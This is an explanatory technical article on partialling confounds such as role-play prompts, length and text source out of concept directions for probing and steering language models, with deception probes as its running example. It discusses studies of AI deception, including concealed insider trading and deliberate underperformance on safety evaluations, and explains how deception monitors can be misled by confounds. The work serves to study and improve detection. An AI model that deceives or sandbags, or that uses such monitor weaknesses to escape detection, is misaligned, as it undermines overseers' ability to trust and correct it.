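# Partialling Out Confounds from Concept Directions Used in Probing and Steering

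## What is a concept direction, and how can it pick up the wrong signal?

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a concept, such as deception, refusal or positive sentiment. They find it by comparing the model's internal states on examples that show the concept with its states on examples that do not. They then use it to detect the concept while the model runs (probing) or to change what the model does (steering). If the deceptive examples are also longer than the honest ones, or follow different instructions, the direction may capture those differences as well as deception. Economists face the same problem when they work with non-experimental data. One of their standard remedies is partialling out, which means removing from a variable the part that other variables predict and working with what is left.

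### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so an activation halfway up the stack is a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. That sum contains many kinds of information. Early researchers looked in activations for parts of speech, word meanings and sentence length.

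To look for a concept, a researcher collects examples and gives each a concept label, written y: 1 if the example shows the concept, 0 if not. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score from the activation,

score = w · h + b,

where training on the labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The vector w is then a concept direction. A simpler recipe, the difference in means, needs no training at all:

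d = (average h where y = 1) − (average h where y = 0).

A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the activation h as the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) collect programming prompts, half asking for a solution in C++ and half for one in Python. They extract a direction from the activations and add it to make the model answer in C++ when the prompt does not ask for it.

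The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, in tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. AUROC measures only ranking, so flagging responses also requires choosing a threshold. With a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats, they reported catching 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2%.

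### How a confound gets in

A nuisance variable, written z, is a measured property of the examples other than the concept. It becomes a confound if it correlates with the concept label in the data and is also reflected in the activations h. For example, length doesn't bias a difference in means if deceptive and honest examples have the same mix of lengths. A property that isn't reflected in h doesn't bias it either.

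Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose that deception moves the activation 1 unit along one axis, and that a role-play prompt ("you are a spy guarding a secret") moves it 3 units along another. Suppose too that 90% of the deceptive examples come with a role-play prompt, but only 10% of the honest ones. The average deceptive activation is then (1, 2.7), the average honest one is (0, 0.3), and the difference in means is (1, 2.4). The "deception direction" points mostly at role-play. Used as a probe, with random noise left out, it gives these scores:

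| Example | Share of its class | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, role-play | 90% | (1, 3) | 8.2 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | 10% | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Honest, role-play | 10% | (0, 3) | 7.2 |
| Honest, no role-play | 90% | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

The ranking fails only when the deceptive example in a pair has no role-play and the honest one does, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.99, too high to suggest a problem. If we apply the same direction to data with the proportions reversed, so that 90% of the honest examples and 10% of the deceptive ones are role-play, these pairs make up 81% of the total. The AUROC drops to 0.19, although deception still moves the activation exactly as before.

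Real deception datasets offer several candidates for z, and the most obvious is the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Models seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers tend to tell them to. One of the training sets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the resulting probe, reports that the same true scientific statements follow the instructions in both classes. The data therefore fit a direction that represents either dishonesty or having received an instruction to be dishonest. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the instructed examples also take their labels directly from the system prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), an analysis of 2,000 deception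 probes, attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the choice of prompt.

Personas raise a similar problem. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds a deception axis by contrasting deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, a broker and a cover-up operator, with honest ones, such as an ombudsman, a fact-checker and an archivist. The two groups presumably also differ in vocabulary, profession and how often they appear as villains in fiction.

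Prompts that assign a persona tend to be longer, because setting up a role takes more words than asking a plain question. *Rift* (2026) tests for the effect of length using 20 geographical facts and a small Qwen model. It compares lying and honest prompts on a rank-based measure of the activations, which is known to grow with text length, and pads the honest prompts with meaningless filler to match the length of the lying ones. Padding closes about a quarter of the gap between the two groups, and the measure still separates them perfectly. *Rift* concludes that the gap is about deception and not length. The test does rule out length, but it doesn't establish that deception is the cause, because only the lying prompts were role-play instructions, and that difference could also explain the gap.

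The source of a text can also reveal its label. If the deceptive responses come from the model under study and the honest ones from another model or a human author, a probe can succeed by detecting who wrote the text. To guard against this in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and, in the families of examples where a model generated its own lies, added rows that model had not written. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages.

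Other confounds can't be found by comparing prompt lengths and sources. Von Klinski and colleagues describe two of them. A model usually assigns higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a truth probe may be detecting likely text instead of truth. And a model trained to be honest breaks a rule when it lies, so a lie probe may be detecting disobedience.

### What counts as deception

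Whether a property is a nuisance depends on what the researcher means by deception, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. The simplest definition counts any false statement as deception, whether or not the model believes it, so an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. Some of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues evaluate were trained only on true and false sentences about city locations and the English translations of Spanish words.

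A stricter definition requires the statement to contradict what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues define lying this way and do not require any intent to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues call their target a "knowing falsehood" and note that it can be true if the model wrongly believes it is false. This definition makes labelling easier, though labellers still need evidence of what the model believes, such as a fact stated earlier in the conversation that the model then contradicts. It also excludes misleading by omission, as the spin doctor does, because the model says nothing it believes to be false.

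The most demanding notion of deception adds intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines it formally with three conditions: one agent intentionally causes another's decision, the other has a false belief about some proposition, and the first does not believe that proposition. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use "strategic deception" in a similar sense, to mean attempting to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They doubt that the field has many examples that can be labelled confidently. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show that behaviour can look deceptive without any intent behind it. Two coin flips decide whether a system announces that it will trade on inside information and whether it will admit doing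 so. A quarter of the time the result looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the system selected it for that reason.

Whether role-play counts as deception depends on how the researcher defines deception. Smith and colleagues compare a model playing a lying character to an actor, who says false things without trying to fool the audience. If deception requires intent, role-play is a nuisance, and a dataset full of it may contain little deception. Von Klinski and colleagues instead measure lying against what the default assistant would say. By their definition, a flat-earther persona that denies that the Earth is round is lying, because the user receives the same wrong answer whatever the model's reason for giving it. Similarly, intent is the target for Smith and colleagues but a nuisance for anyone who wants to detect knowing falsehoods in general. No statistical method can settle this, so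 the researcher has to choose the concept before deciding which properties to hold fixed. Someone who adjusts for intent while looking for strategic deception will remove what they wanted to find.

The prompt can change the model's belief as well as its behaviour. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They conclude that its statements about its identity in that setting are better described as honest. In such a case, the prompt is a nuisance variable that also affects whether the label is right.

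### Three claims about one direction

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports that researchers have taken a high probe score as evidence of the quality of a model's representation and of how readable or extractable the information in it is. It helps to distinguish the claims that a deception direction predicts the label, that it encodes the concept, and that the model uses it.

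The weakest claim is that the direction predicts the label, meaning that it separates examples labelled deceptive from examples labelled honest in this dataset and in others collected the same way. A high AUROC on held-out examples establishes this, and even the contaminated direction in the table above would pass. Prediction is enough for some purposes. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) allow that a merely correlated signal can be acceptable if the correlation also holds where the probe will be used. But a deception monitor has to work on conversations that nobody set up with an honest or dishonest prompt, and the correlation may not hold there.

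A direction encodes deception if it still separates deceptive from honest examples when they share the same prompt, persona, length and source. To test this, Von Klinski and colleagues place the true and false answers to each question under the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer reveals the label. One probe that had scored 0.901 with differing prompts falls to 0.328. Some datasets don't allow this kind of comparison. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trains probes on a game in which a model should tell a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. In the rounds with an ally, the true bit and the answer required by the rules are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those rounds could be measuring either.

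A model uses a direction if that direction causally contributes to its behaviour. Even a perfectly controlled comparison does not establish this, because models carry information that never affects their behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this on synthetic tasks, where probes recovered properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. Barez and colleagues therefore accept probing as evidence that a model encodes a property, but not that the model uses it.

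To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers intervene on its activations. They can add the direction and see whether behaviour shifts, or remove the activation's component along it and see whether behaviour suffers. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged output after removal does not show that the model wasn't using the information. They also note that a steering vector may act on several features at once. For example, a vector that mostly represents role-play could make a model say false things by putting it in character. The vector would have caused the false statements, but this would be poor evidence that it represents deception. Success at steering also does not guarantee success at detection, since Hsu and colleagues found that directions learned by fine-tuning steered well but detected concepts only slightly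 better than random directions did.

### Comparing like with like

The econometric approach addresses the claim about encoding by comparing deceptive and honest examples that are alike in the other properties. Among the examples with a role-play prompt in the invented data above, the deceptive ones are at (1, 3) and the honest ones at (0, 3), so the difference is (1, 0), which is deception alone. The examples without role-play also give (1, 0). The role-play component disappears because it is the same on both sides of each comparison.

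Matching deceptive examples with honest ones is easy when they must share only one yes-or-no property. When length, persona, topic and source model all vary together, a deceptive example may have no honest match, but regression can estimate what the match's activations would have been. Suppose a deceptive response is 400 tokens long and the dataset has no honest responses of that length, but many of 350 and 450 tokens. A regression uses those to estimate how activations change with length, and from that predicts the activations of an honest 400-token response. The researcher then compares the deceptive response's activations with that prediction.

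## What does partialling out do to a concept direction?

To compare deceptive and honest examples that are alike in prompt or length, a researcher can regress the activations on the concept label and the nuisance variable together:

h = c + a·y + b·z + e.

Here c is a constant, a is the change in the activation when the label goes from 0 to 1 and z stays the same, b is the change when z rises by one, and e is the residual, which the regression leaves unexplained. Least squares chooses c, a and b to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Because h is a vector, this is one regression per coordinate, perhaps several thousand in all. The coefficients on y from these regressions form the vector a, which is the adjusted concept direction. Partialling out gives exactly the same vector in two steps, which make it easier to see which examples determine it.

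### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, use linear regression for partialling out. To partial z out of the label, regress y on z and a constant, and keep the residual, written ỹ. The same operation on the activations gives h̃. According to the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, the coefficient on y in the full regression equals the coefficient from regressing h̃ on ỹ alone:

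a = average of (ỹ·h̃) / average of (ỹ²).

The proof takes a few lines. Least squares leaves a residual e that averages zero and is uncorrelated with y and z, since otherwise a change in the coefficients would reduce the squared error further. Now partial z out of both sides of the full regression. The terms c and b·z vanish, because z and a constant predict them perfectly, and e stays as it is, because z doesn't predict it at all. What remains is

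h̃ = a·ỹ + e.

We multiply both sides by ỹ and take averages. The residual label ỹ is a combination of y, z and a constant, so it is uncorrelated with e and the last term averages to zero. Dividing by the average of ỹ², which is nonzero as long as z does not predict the label perfectly, gives the formula.

A researcher needs to residualize the label but not the activations. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same point about regressors and outcomes in general. Partialling z out of h subtracts a linear function of z, and ỹ is uncorrelated with z, so the average of ỹ·h equals the average of ỹ·h̃. The researcher can therefore run one regression, of y on z, and then average the raw activations with the residual labels as weights.

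The opposite shortcut is to partial z out of the activations only and then take the difference in means. This gives the vector a multiplied by the share of the label's variance that z does not explain. With a single concept label, the result is too short but still points the right way, so a probe would rank examples the same way a would, while a steering vector would push too weakly at a given strength. With several concept labels, the same mistake mixes their directions.

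Residualizing both the label and the activations still matters for the standard errors. *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (Ding, 2020) shows that when both are residualized, the standard errors match those of the full regression, apart from a correction for the number of variables in some versions. If only the label is residualized, the coefficient is right but the standard error is wrong, because the unexplained variation still includes the influence of z on the activations.

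Econometricians named the theorem after Ragnar Frisch, Frederick Waugh and Michael Lovell. In the 1930s, economists disagreed about how to handle data that drift over time. Some removed the trend from each series before running a regression, and others added time to the regression as a variable. Frisch and Waugh proved in 1933 that the two methods give the same coefficient, and Lovell extended the result in 1963 from time trends to any set of variables. The British statistician George Udny Yule had already proved the theorem in 1907, so Basu (2023), in *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem*, adds his name. Corielli (2025), in *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas*, explains that Yule wanted a general account of what a regression coefficient means. Astronomers had used regression to estimate quantities whose meaning they already knew from theory, such as the elements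 of an orbit, but other disciplines had begun to use it to summarize data without such a theory. Concept directions are in a similar position, since no theory of language models fixes in advance what a given vector in activation space stands for.

The theorem is algebraic and holds for any dataset, so *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), another textbook, cautions against reading too much into the phrase "holding other variables constant", because nobody held anything constant when collecting the data. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise note that such a coefficient describes how a prediction changes and generally has nothing to do with causality. The vector a reflects a comparison between examples with the same z only to the extent that the straight-line formula describes how the activations change with z. More flexible nuisance models relax that requirement.

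### Omitted variable bias

The difference in means is also the slope from regressing h on y alone. That slope is the covariance of y and h divided by the variance of y. If a share p of the examples is deceptive, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average activations, and the variance is p(1 − p), so the slope equals the difference in means. *Long Story Short* (2021), which extends this analysis to machine learning, calls a regression that leaves out a relevant variable "short" and one that includes it "long".

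To see what the short regression returns, average the long one separately over the deceptive and the honest examples and subtract. The constant cancels, the residuals average to zero in each group, and the result is

d = a + δ·b,

where δ is the average of z among the deceptive examples minus its average among the honest ones. Econometricians call δ·b the omitted variable bias. It is zero if δ = 0 or b = 0, the two cases in which z is not a confound. Statisticians know the same identity as Cochran's formula, after a 1938 paper, though *Linear Model and Extensions* notes that Cochran credited it to Ronald Fisher.

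Calling δ·b a bias assumes that z is a nuisance. In the textbook, the same formula also splits a total association into a direct part, a, and an indirect part that runs through z. If lying causes a model to write longer answers, the length component of d is partly a consequence of deception, and someone who wants to capture everything that deception does to the activations would want to keep it.

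The following invented example differs from the earlier one in that role-play now moves the activation partly along the same axis as deception. Half the examples are deceptive, and half have a role-play prompt. Deception moves the activation by a = (1, 0) and role-play moves it by b = (1.2, 1.6), which is twice as far. As before, 90% of the deceptive examples and 10% of the honest ones are role-play, so δ = 0.8. The difference in means is

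d = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (1.2, 1.6) = (1.96, 1.28).

Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between d and a is 0.84, but most of the separation that d produces between the groups comes from role-play. If a researcher scales d to length 1 and uses it to score examples, the average deceptive example scores 2.34 higher than the average honest one. Deception contributes a·d/|d| = 0.84 of that gap, or 36%, and role-play contributes δ·b·d/|d| = 1.50. The cosine does not account for how far role-play moves the activations or how unevenly it is spread between the groups.

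The formula also describes what is left after an incomplete adjustment. If a researcher adjusts for role-play but never measures length, the direction still reflects any difference in length between deceptive and honest examples with the same kind of prompt. Suppose role-play answers are 100 tokens longer whether or not they are deceptive. Deceptive answers are then 80 tokens longer on average than honest ones, but including role-play in the regression removes this whole difference. If deceptive answers are also 40 tokens longer than honest ones under the same kind of prompt, 40 tokens' worth of length remains in the direction.

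### The adjustment by hand

For 100 examples with these proportions, regressing y on z gives a predicted label of 0.9 for each role-play example and 0.1 for each of the rest. Subtracting the predicted label from the actual label gives the residual labels below. The activations don't include random noise.

| Example | Number | Activation h | Label y | Predicted label | Residual ỹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
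| Deceptive, role-play | 45 | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive, no role-play | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Honest, role-play | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Honest, no role-play | 45 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The sum of ỹ·h over all the examples is

4.5 × (2.2, 1.6) + 4.5 × (1, 0) − 4.5 × (1.2, 1.6) − 4.5 × (0, 0) = (9, 0),

and the sum of ỹ² is 9. Dividing gives (1, 0), which is a.

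An example gets a large weight if its label is unlikely given its prompt. The 5 deceptive examples without role-play together count as much as the 45 with it. The sum rearranges to half the difference in means among role-play examples plus half the difference in means among the rest.

Ding proves the general version for a nuisance variable with a fixed set of values. The regression computes the difference in means at each value, then averages these differences, weighting each by the number of examples there times e(1 − e), where e is the share of those examples that are deceptive. The weights don't matter if deception moves the activations in the same way under every prompt. Otherwise, the regression gives extra weight, for their size, to prompts with a more even mix of labels. For instance, if half the data come from a prompt with 50% deceptive answers and half from one with 90%, the first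 prompt gets 74% of the weight. Ding criticises the method for this, because the result is not the average over the dataset. One alternative Ding discusses is adding interaction terms, which let the effect differ from prompt to prompt.

### The cost in precision

Adjustment makes the estimate noisier. In the example, the correlation between y and z is 0.8, so z explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance of y and leaves 36% to estimate a from. If the noise has the same variance for all examples, the standard error of each coordinate of a is

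noise standard deviation / (√n × standard deviation of ỹ),

where n is the number of examples. The standard deviation of y is 0.5 and that of ỹ is 0.6 times as large, or 0.3. The standard error is therefore 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times what it would be if role-play were equally common in both groups. Making up for that takes about 2.8 times as many examples. The loss comes from the rare cases. Each of the two comparisons sets 45 examples against 5, and an average over 5 examples is noisy.

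In a real activation, these errors accumulate over thousands of coordinates. Suppose that the example's two axes belong to a space of 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the adjusted and unadjusted directions both have a cosine of about 0.83 with a, so the correction gains nothing by this measure. With 10,000 examples, the adjusted direction's cosine rises to about 0.98, but the unadjusted direction's is still only 0.84, because more data doesn't reduce its bias. Cosine penalizes both kinds of error equally, even though the adjusted direction's error is random and the unadjusted direction's is consistently toward role-play.

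### The regression that a probe fits

A linear probe swaps the two sides of the regression, with the label now as the outcome. Many probes use logistic regression, but least squares shows the same behaviour with simpler arithmetic. In the example, the best weights depend on how noisy the activations are. This table gives the change in the probe's score when an example becomes deceptive and when it becomes role-play:

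| Noise per coordinate (standard deviation) | Effect of deception on score | Effect of role-play on score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Without noise, the weights (1, −0.75) recover the label exactly, and role-play has no effect on the score because 1.2 × 1 − 1.6 × 0.75 = 0. With noise, the shift in activation caused by deception no longer predicts the label reliably on its own. A fit that minimizes prediction error therefore also uses role-play, which is easier to detect because it moves the activation twice as far, and which matches the label 90% of the time. At a noise level of 1, the score responds about twice as strongly to role-play as to deception. As the noise grows further, the weight vector approaches the direction of the difference in means, for which the ratio is 2.2 to 1.

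Adding z to the probe's regression makes it predict y from h and z together. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem applies again, with y now as the outcome, so the weights on h are those from regressing ỹ on h̃. At a noise level of 1 they are (0.08, 0), which points along a. The coefficient on z is 0.63, so most of the prediction now comes from the prompt. A predictive fit ignores z only if z adds no information about the label beyond what the activations already contain. Otherwise it uses z directly when z is available, and through the activations when it isn't. To get an adjusted probe from this regression, a researcher has to keep the weights on h and discard the term in z. This makes the predictions less accurate on data with the same mix of prompts, as intended.

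The adjusted weights of a probe need not equal the adjusted direction a. They are parallel here only because the noise is equal and independent across coordinates. If two coordinates share noise, a probe can subtract one from the other to cancel it, even if deception moves only one of them. For a single coordinate of h, the usual t-statistic for its association with the label, given z, is the same whichever of the two is the outcome, though the coefficients can differ in size. *Linear Model and Extensions* sets the proof of the t-statistic result as an exercise. The theorem that equates partialling z out first with adding z to the fit is exact only for least squares, so the two methods can give different results for a logistic probe.

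Even with a perfect estimate of a, role-play can affect the scores of examples along that direction. In the example, a role-play prompt raises the score along a by 1.2 because b has a component in that direction. Removing this effect requires projecting b out of a, a geometric operation on the vector itself.

### A test on 256 concepts

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) apply the adjusted regression to 256 concepts at once. They use embeddings of object photographs instead of a language model's activations. The embeddings come from SigLIP 2, an encoder that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space. The same problem arises, because if red things in the photographs are often round, the difference in means for "red" picks up some of "round".

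The method needs a yes-or-no label for every concept on every image. To get these labels, Zhou and Gerych had Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, write short descriptions of the objects in 18,211 training images. They merged synonyms, kept the 256 most common concepts and had the model judge whether each one applied to each image. This last step was necessary because free descriptions leave things out. The model listed 8.2 properties per image on average but confirmed 22.5 when asked about each one. Without the second step, the regression would have treated every omission as an absence. A deception dataset would have the same problem if its creators recorded a persona only when they happened to notice one.

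They then regress the embeddings on all the labels together:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n.

The rows of Y hold the labels of the n images and the rows of Z hold their embeddings, both with their averages subtracted, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of B is the direction for one concept, adjusted for the other 255. The number α is a ridge penalty, which keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated but leaves a little of the confounding in place. With the paper's value of 0.01, the deception direction in the running example would be 0.91a + 0.07b. Relative to a, this direction contains about a tenth as much role-play as the difference in means does.

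Concept directions may still overlap after adjustment, because the model itself may represent the two concepts along overlapping directions. In the running example, the difference-in-means vectors for deception and role-play have a cosine of 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. The true directions have a cosine of 0.6, which regression recovers but can't reduce. To reduce the remaining overlap, Zhou and Gerych train two small networks, called adapters, that transform the embeddings of images and captions. The training pushes the concept directions apart while keeping each image's embedding close to that of its caption.

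Their measure of overlap is the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of directions, which is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular. They also test whether the directions can be combined. They take ten properties of an image, add up how strongly each of 278 images scores on them, and check whether the right image is among the top five. The images show types of object that were not in the training data. Averages over five training runs were:

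| How they estimated the directions | What the adapters learned | Overlap | Right image in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Matching captions only | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Joint regression | Matching captions only | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Difference in means | Also separating the differences in means | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Joint regression | Also separating the differences in means | 0.109 | 51.8% |
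| Joint regression | Also separating the regression directions | 0.057 | 72.8% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of partialling out, since the embeddings are the same and only the estimate differs. Overlap falls by 35%, so about a third of the apparent overlap came from concepts that occur together in the photographs. Retrieval hardly changes. It improved to 72.8% only after training the adapters on the adjusted directions, which barely affected ordinary matching of images to captions (96.7% against 96.8% before). Making the directions exactly perpendicular after training, without changing the embeddings, reached only 65.7%. Changing the embeddings is reasonable for someone who wants a more convenient representation, but only the regression step helps show what an existing model represents.

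The unadjusted directions, which are differences in means, detected concepts better than the full method did. On 174 of the concepts, they reached an average AUROC of 0.907 on the test images, against 0.868 for the full method. Zhou and Gerych expected this, because a difference in means can use correlated concepts as extra evidence. The two methods differ in their adapters as well as their estimates, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gap. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, where the same properties presumably tend to occur together, so relying on those correlations still helped. A test on images where red things are seldom round would show how much of the 0.907 depends on such correlations.

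Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that the regression adjusts only for concepts on the list, and they do not claim to have isolated causal effects. The omitted variable formula still applies to any concept they left off. For example, they told Gemma to judge only the object and ignore the background and lighting, so if metal objects tend to appear in brighter photographs, the direction for "metal" may still contain some brightness.

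## Why do a detector and a steering vector need different corrections?

Interpretability researchers often try to remove a confound from a concept direction by projecting it off. Given a concept direction d and a confound direction b, they subtract from d its component along b:

d − (d·b / b·b) b.

Projecting b off leaves a vector perpendicular to b. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) lists this step as "partial out confounds", but partialling out is a different operation. It compares deceptive and honest examples that have the same kind of prompt, whereas projecting off uses only the two vectors and removes their overlap whatever its cause.

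Partialling out removes only the overlap that arises because the concepts occur together in the dataset. Projecting off also removes any overlap in how the model represents them. A steering vector should keep this second overlap, but a detector usually has to remove it.

### Both operations on the running example

In the running example, the deception direction is a = (1, 0), the role-play direction is b = (1.2, 1.6), and the difference in means is d = a + 0.8b = (1.96, 1.28). Projecting d off b gives

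(1.96, 1.28) − 1.1 × (1.2, 1.6) = (0.64, −0.48),

which has a cosine of 0.80 with a. The projection subtracts 1.1b from a + 0.8b, which leaves a − 0.3b. The table shows what each direction adds when used for steering, and how much its score changes with deception and with role-play when used as a probe. For the scores, each direction has length 1.

| Direction | Vector | What steering adds | Effect of deception on score | Effect of role-play on score |
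|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1.96, 1.28) | a + 0.8b | 0.84 | 1.88 |
| Regression direction | (1, 0) | a | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Difference in means, projected off b | (0.64, −0.48) | a − 0.3b | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Difference in means, projected off the naive role-play direction | (0.14, −0.18) | 0.27a − 0.11b | 0.62 | −0.50 |

For detection, the projected direction is better than the true direction, a. An honest role-play example scores 1.2 along a, higher than a deceptive example without role-play, which scores 1. If 90% of the honest examples and 10% of the deceptive ones are role-play, even a perfect estimate of a has an AUROC of 0.19. The projected direction gives every deceptive example the same score and every honest example a lower one, so without noise its AUROC is 1 for any mix of prompts.

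This makes the detector somewhat less sensitive, since deception now moves the score by 0.80 instead of 1. With noise of 0.5 per coordinate, the AUROC among examples with the same kind of prompt falls from 0.92 to 0.87. If the role-play conversations are known, the monitor can avoid this loss by scoring along a and subtracting 1.2 from the scores of those conversations.

For steering, a is better. Adding it to an honest activation gives the activation of a deceptive example with the same prompt, so (0, 0) becomes (1, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) becomes (2.2, 1.6). Adding the projected direction to (0, 0) gives (0.64, −0.48), where there are no examples. This makes the activation more deceptive, but also less like role-play than the activation from an ordinary prompt.

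The calculation so far assumes that the researcher knows b. In practice, researchers often estimate the confound direction the same way as the concept direction, by taking the difference in means between examples with and without role-play. That difference contains deception, for the same reason that d contains role-play. Here it is b + 0.8a = (2.0, 1.6). Projecting it out of d leaves a vector whose cosine with a is only 0.62, and a role-play prompt now lowers the score by 0.50, almost as much as deception raises it.

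The remaining vector is also less than a tenth as long as d, so estimation noise matters more. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, the vector's cosine with a drops to about 0.44. A researcher who wants to project off role-play should therefore take b from the regression that gives a, where b is the coefficient on z.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. They warn that a surgeon who used filter weights to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

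The paper's simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor from the first cancels the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal reaches only the first sensor. In another example, the second sensor's average is the same in both experimental conditions, yet the best classifier gives that sensor twice the weight of the first. Using both sensors raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92, because the second helps cancel noise in the first.

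A probe is a filter, and a steering vector should be a pattern. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) learn both directions for each concept in image models. They use the filter to find where in an image the concept appears, and the pattern to test how the image model's prediction changes with more or less of the concept. They start from a simple model in which an activation is a signal direction times the amount of the concept, plus a distractor direction times some unrelated amount. The filter must be perpendicular to the distractor direction and have a dot product of 1 with the signal direction. If a is the signal direction and b is the distractor direction, the filter is (1, −0.75), which is the noise-free probe from the regression of y on h. It points in the same direction as (0.64, −0.48).

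Filters and patterns differ even without a confound. In an example from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), the activations of true and false statements differ along a truth direction. Both groups also vary along a second direction that is unrelated to truth but not perpendicular to the truth direction. The difference in means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression instead finds the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, which classifies better but is tilted away from the truth direction. Likewise, in the running example, if role-play were equally common among deceptive and honest examples, the difference in means would be a, but the best probe with little noise would still be close to (1, −0.75).

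The covariance matrix of the activations, written Σ, links the two. Haufe and colleagues prove that for a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

Σw,

which is the covariance of each coordinate with the filter's output. Filter and pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is rare in real data. Neuroscientists use this conversion routinely. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity.

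The conversion doesn't remove confounds, however. Haufe and colleagues note that for a classifier fitted by least squares, the resulting pattern is exactly the covariance between the measurements and the label. With a yes-or-no label, that is proportional to the difference in means. In the running example without noise,

Σ = [1.09, 0.80; 0.80, 0.64], and Σ × (1, −0.75) = (0.49, 0.32) = 0.25d.

So a probe that ignores role-play still has a pattern that consists largely of role-play. This is because the pattern describes everything that varies with the probe's output, and in these data role-play varies with deception. To get the direction a instead, one can partial role-play out of the activations before computing the covariance matrix. The matrix is then [0.09, 0; 0, 0], and multiplying it by the same probe gives (0.09, 0), which points along a. Turning a probe into a steering vector therefore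 requires both partialling out the confound and multiplying by the covariance matrix.

### Erasing a nuisance variable from the activations

Concept erasure edits the activations, rather than correcting a direction, so that no linear probe can detect the nuisance variable in them. If that variable is role-play, a probe trained on the edited activations can't use it directly.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict z from the activations, removes from every activation its component along the classifier's weights, then trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats. One round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the information about z.

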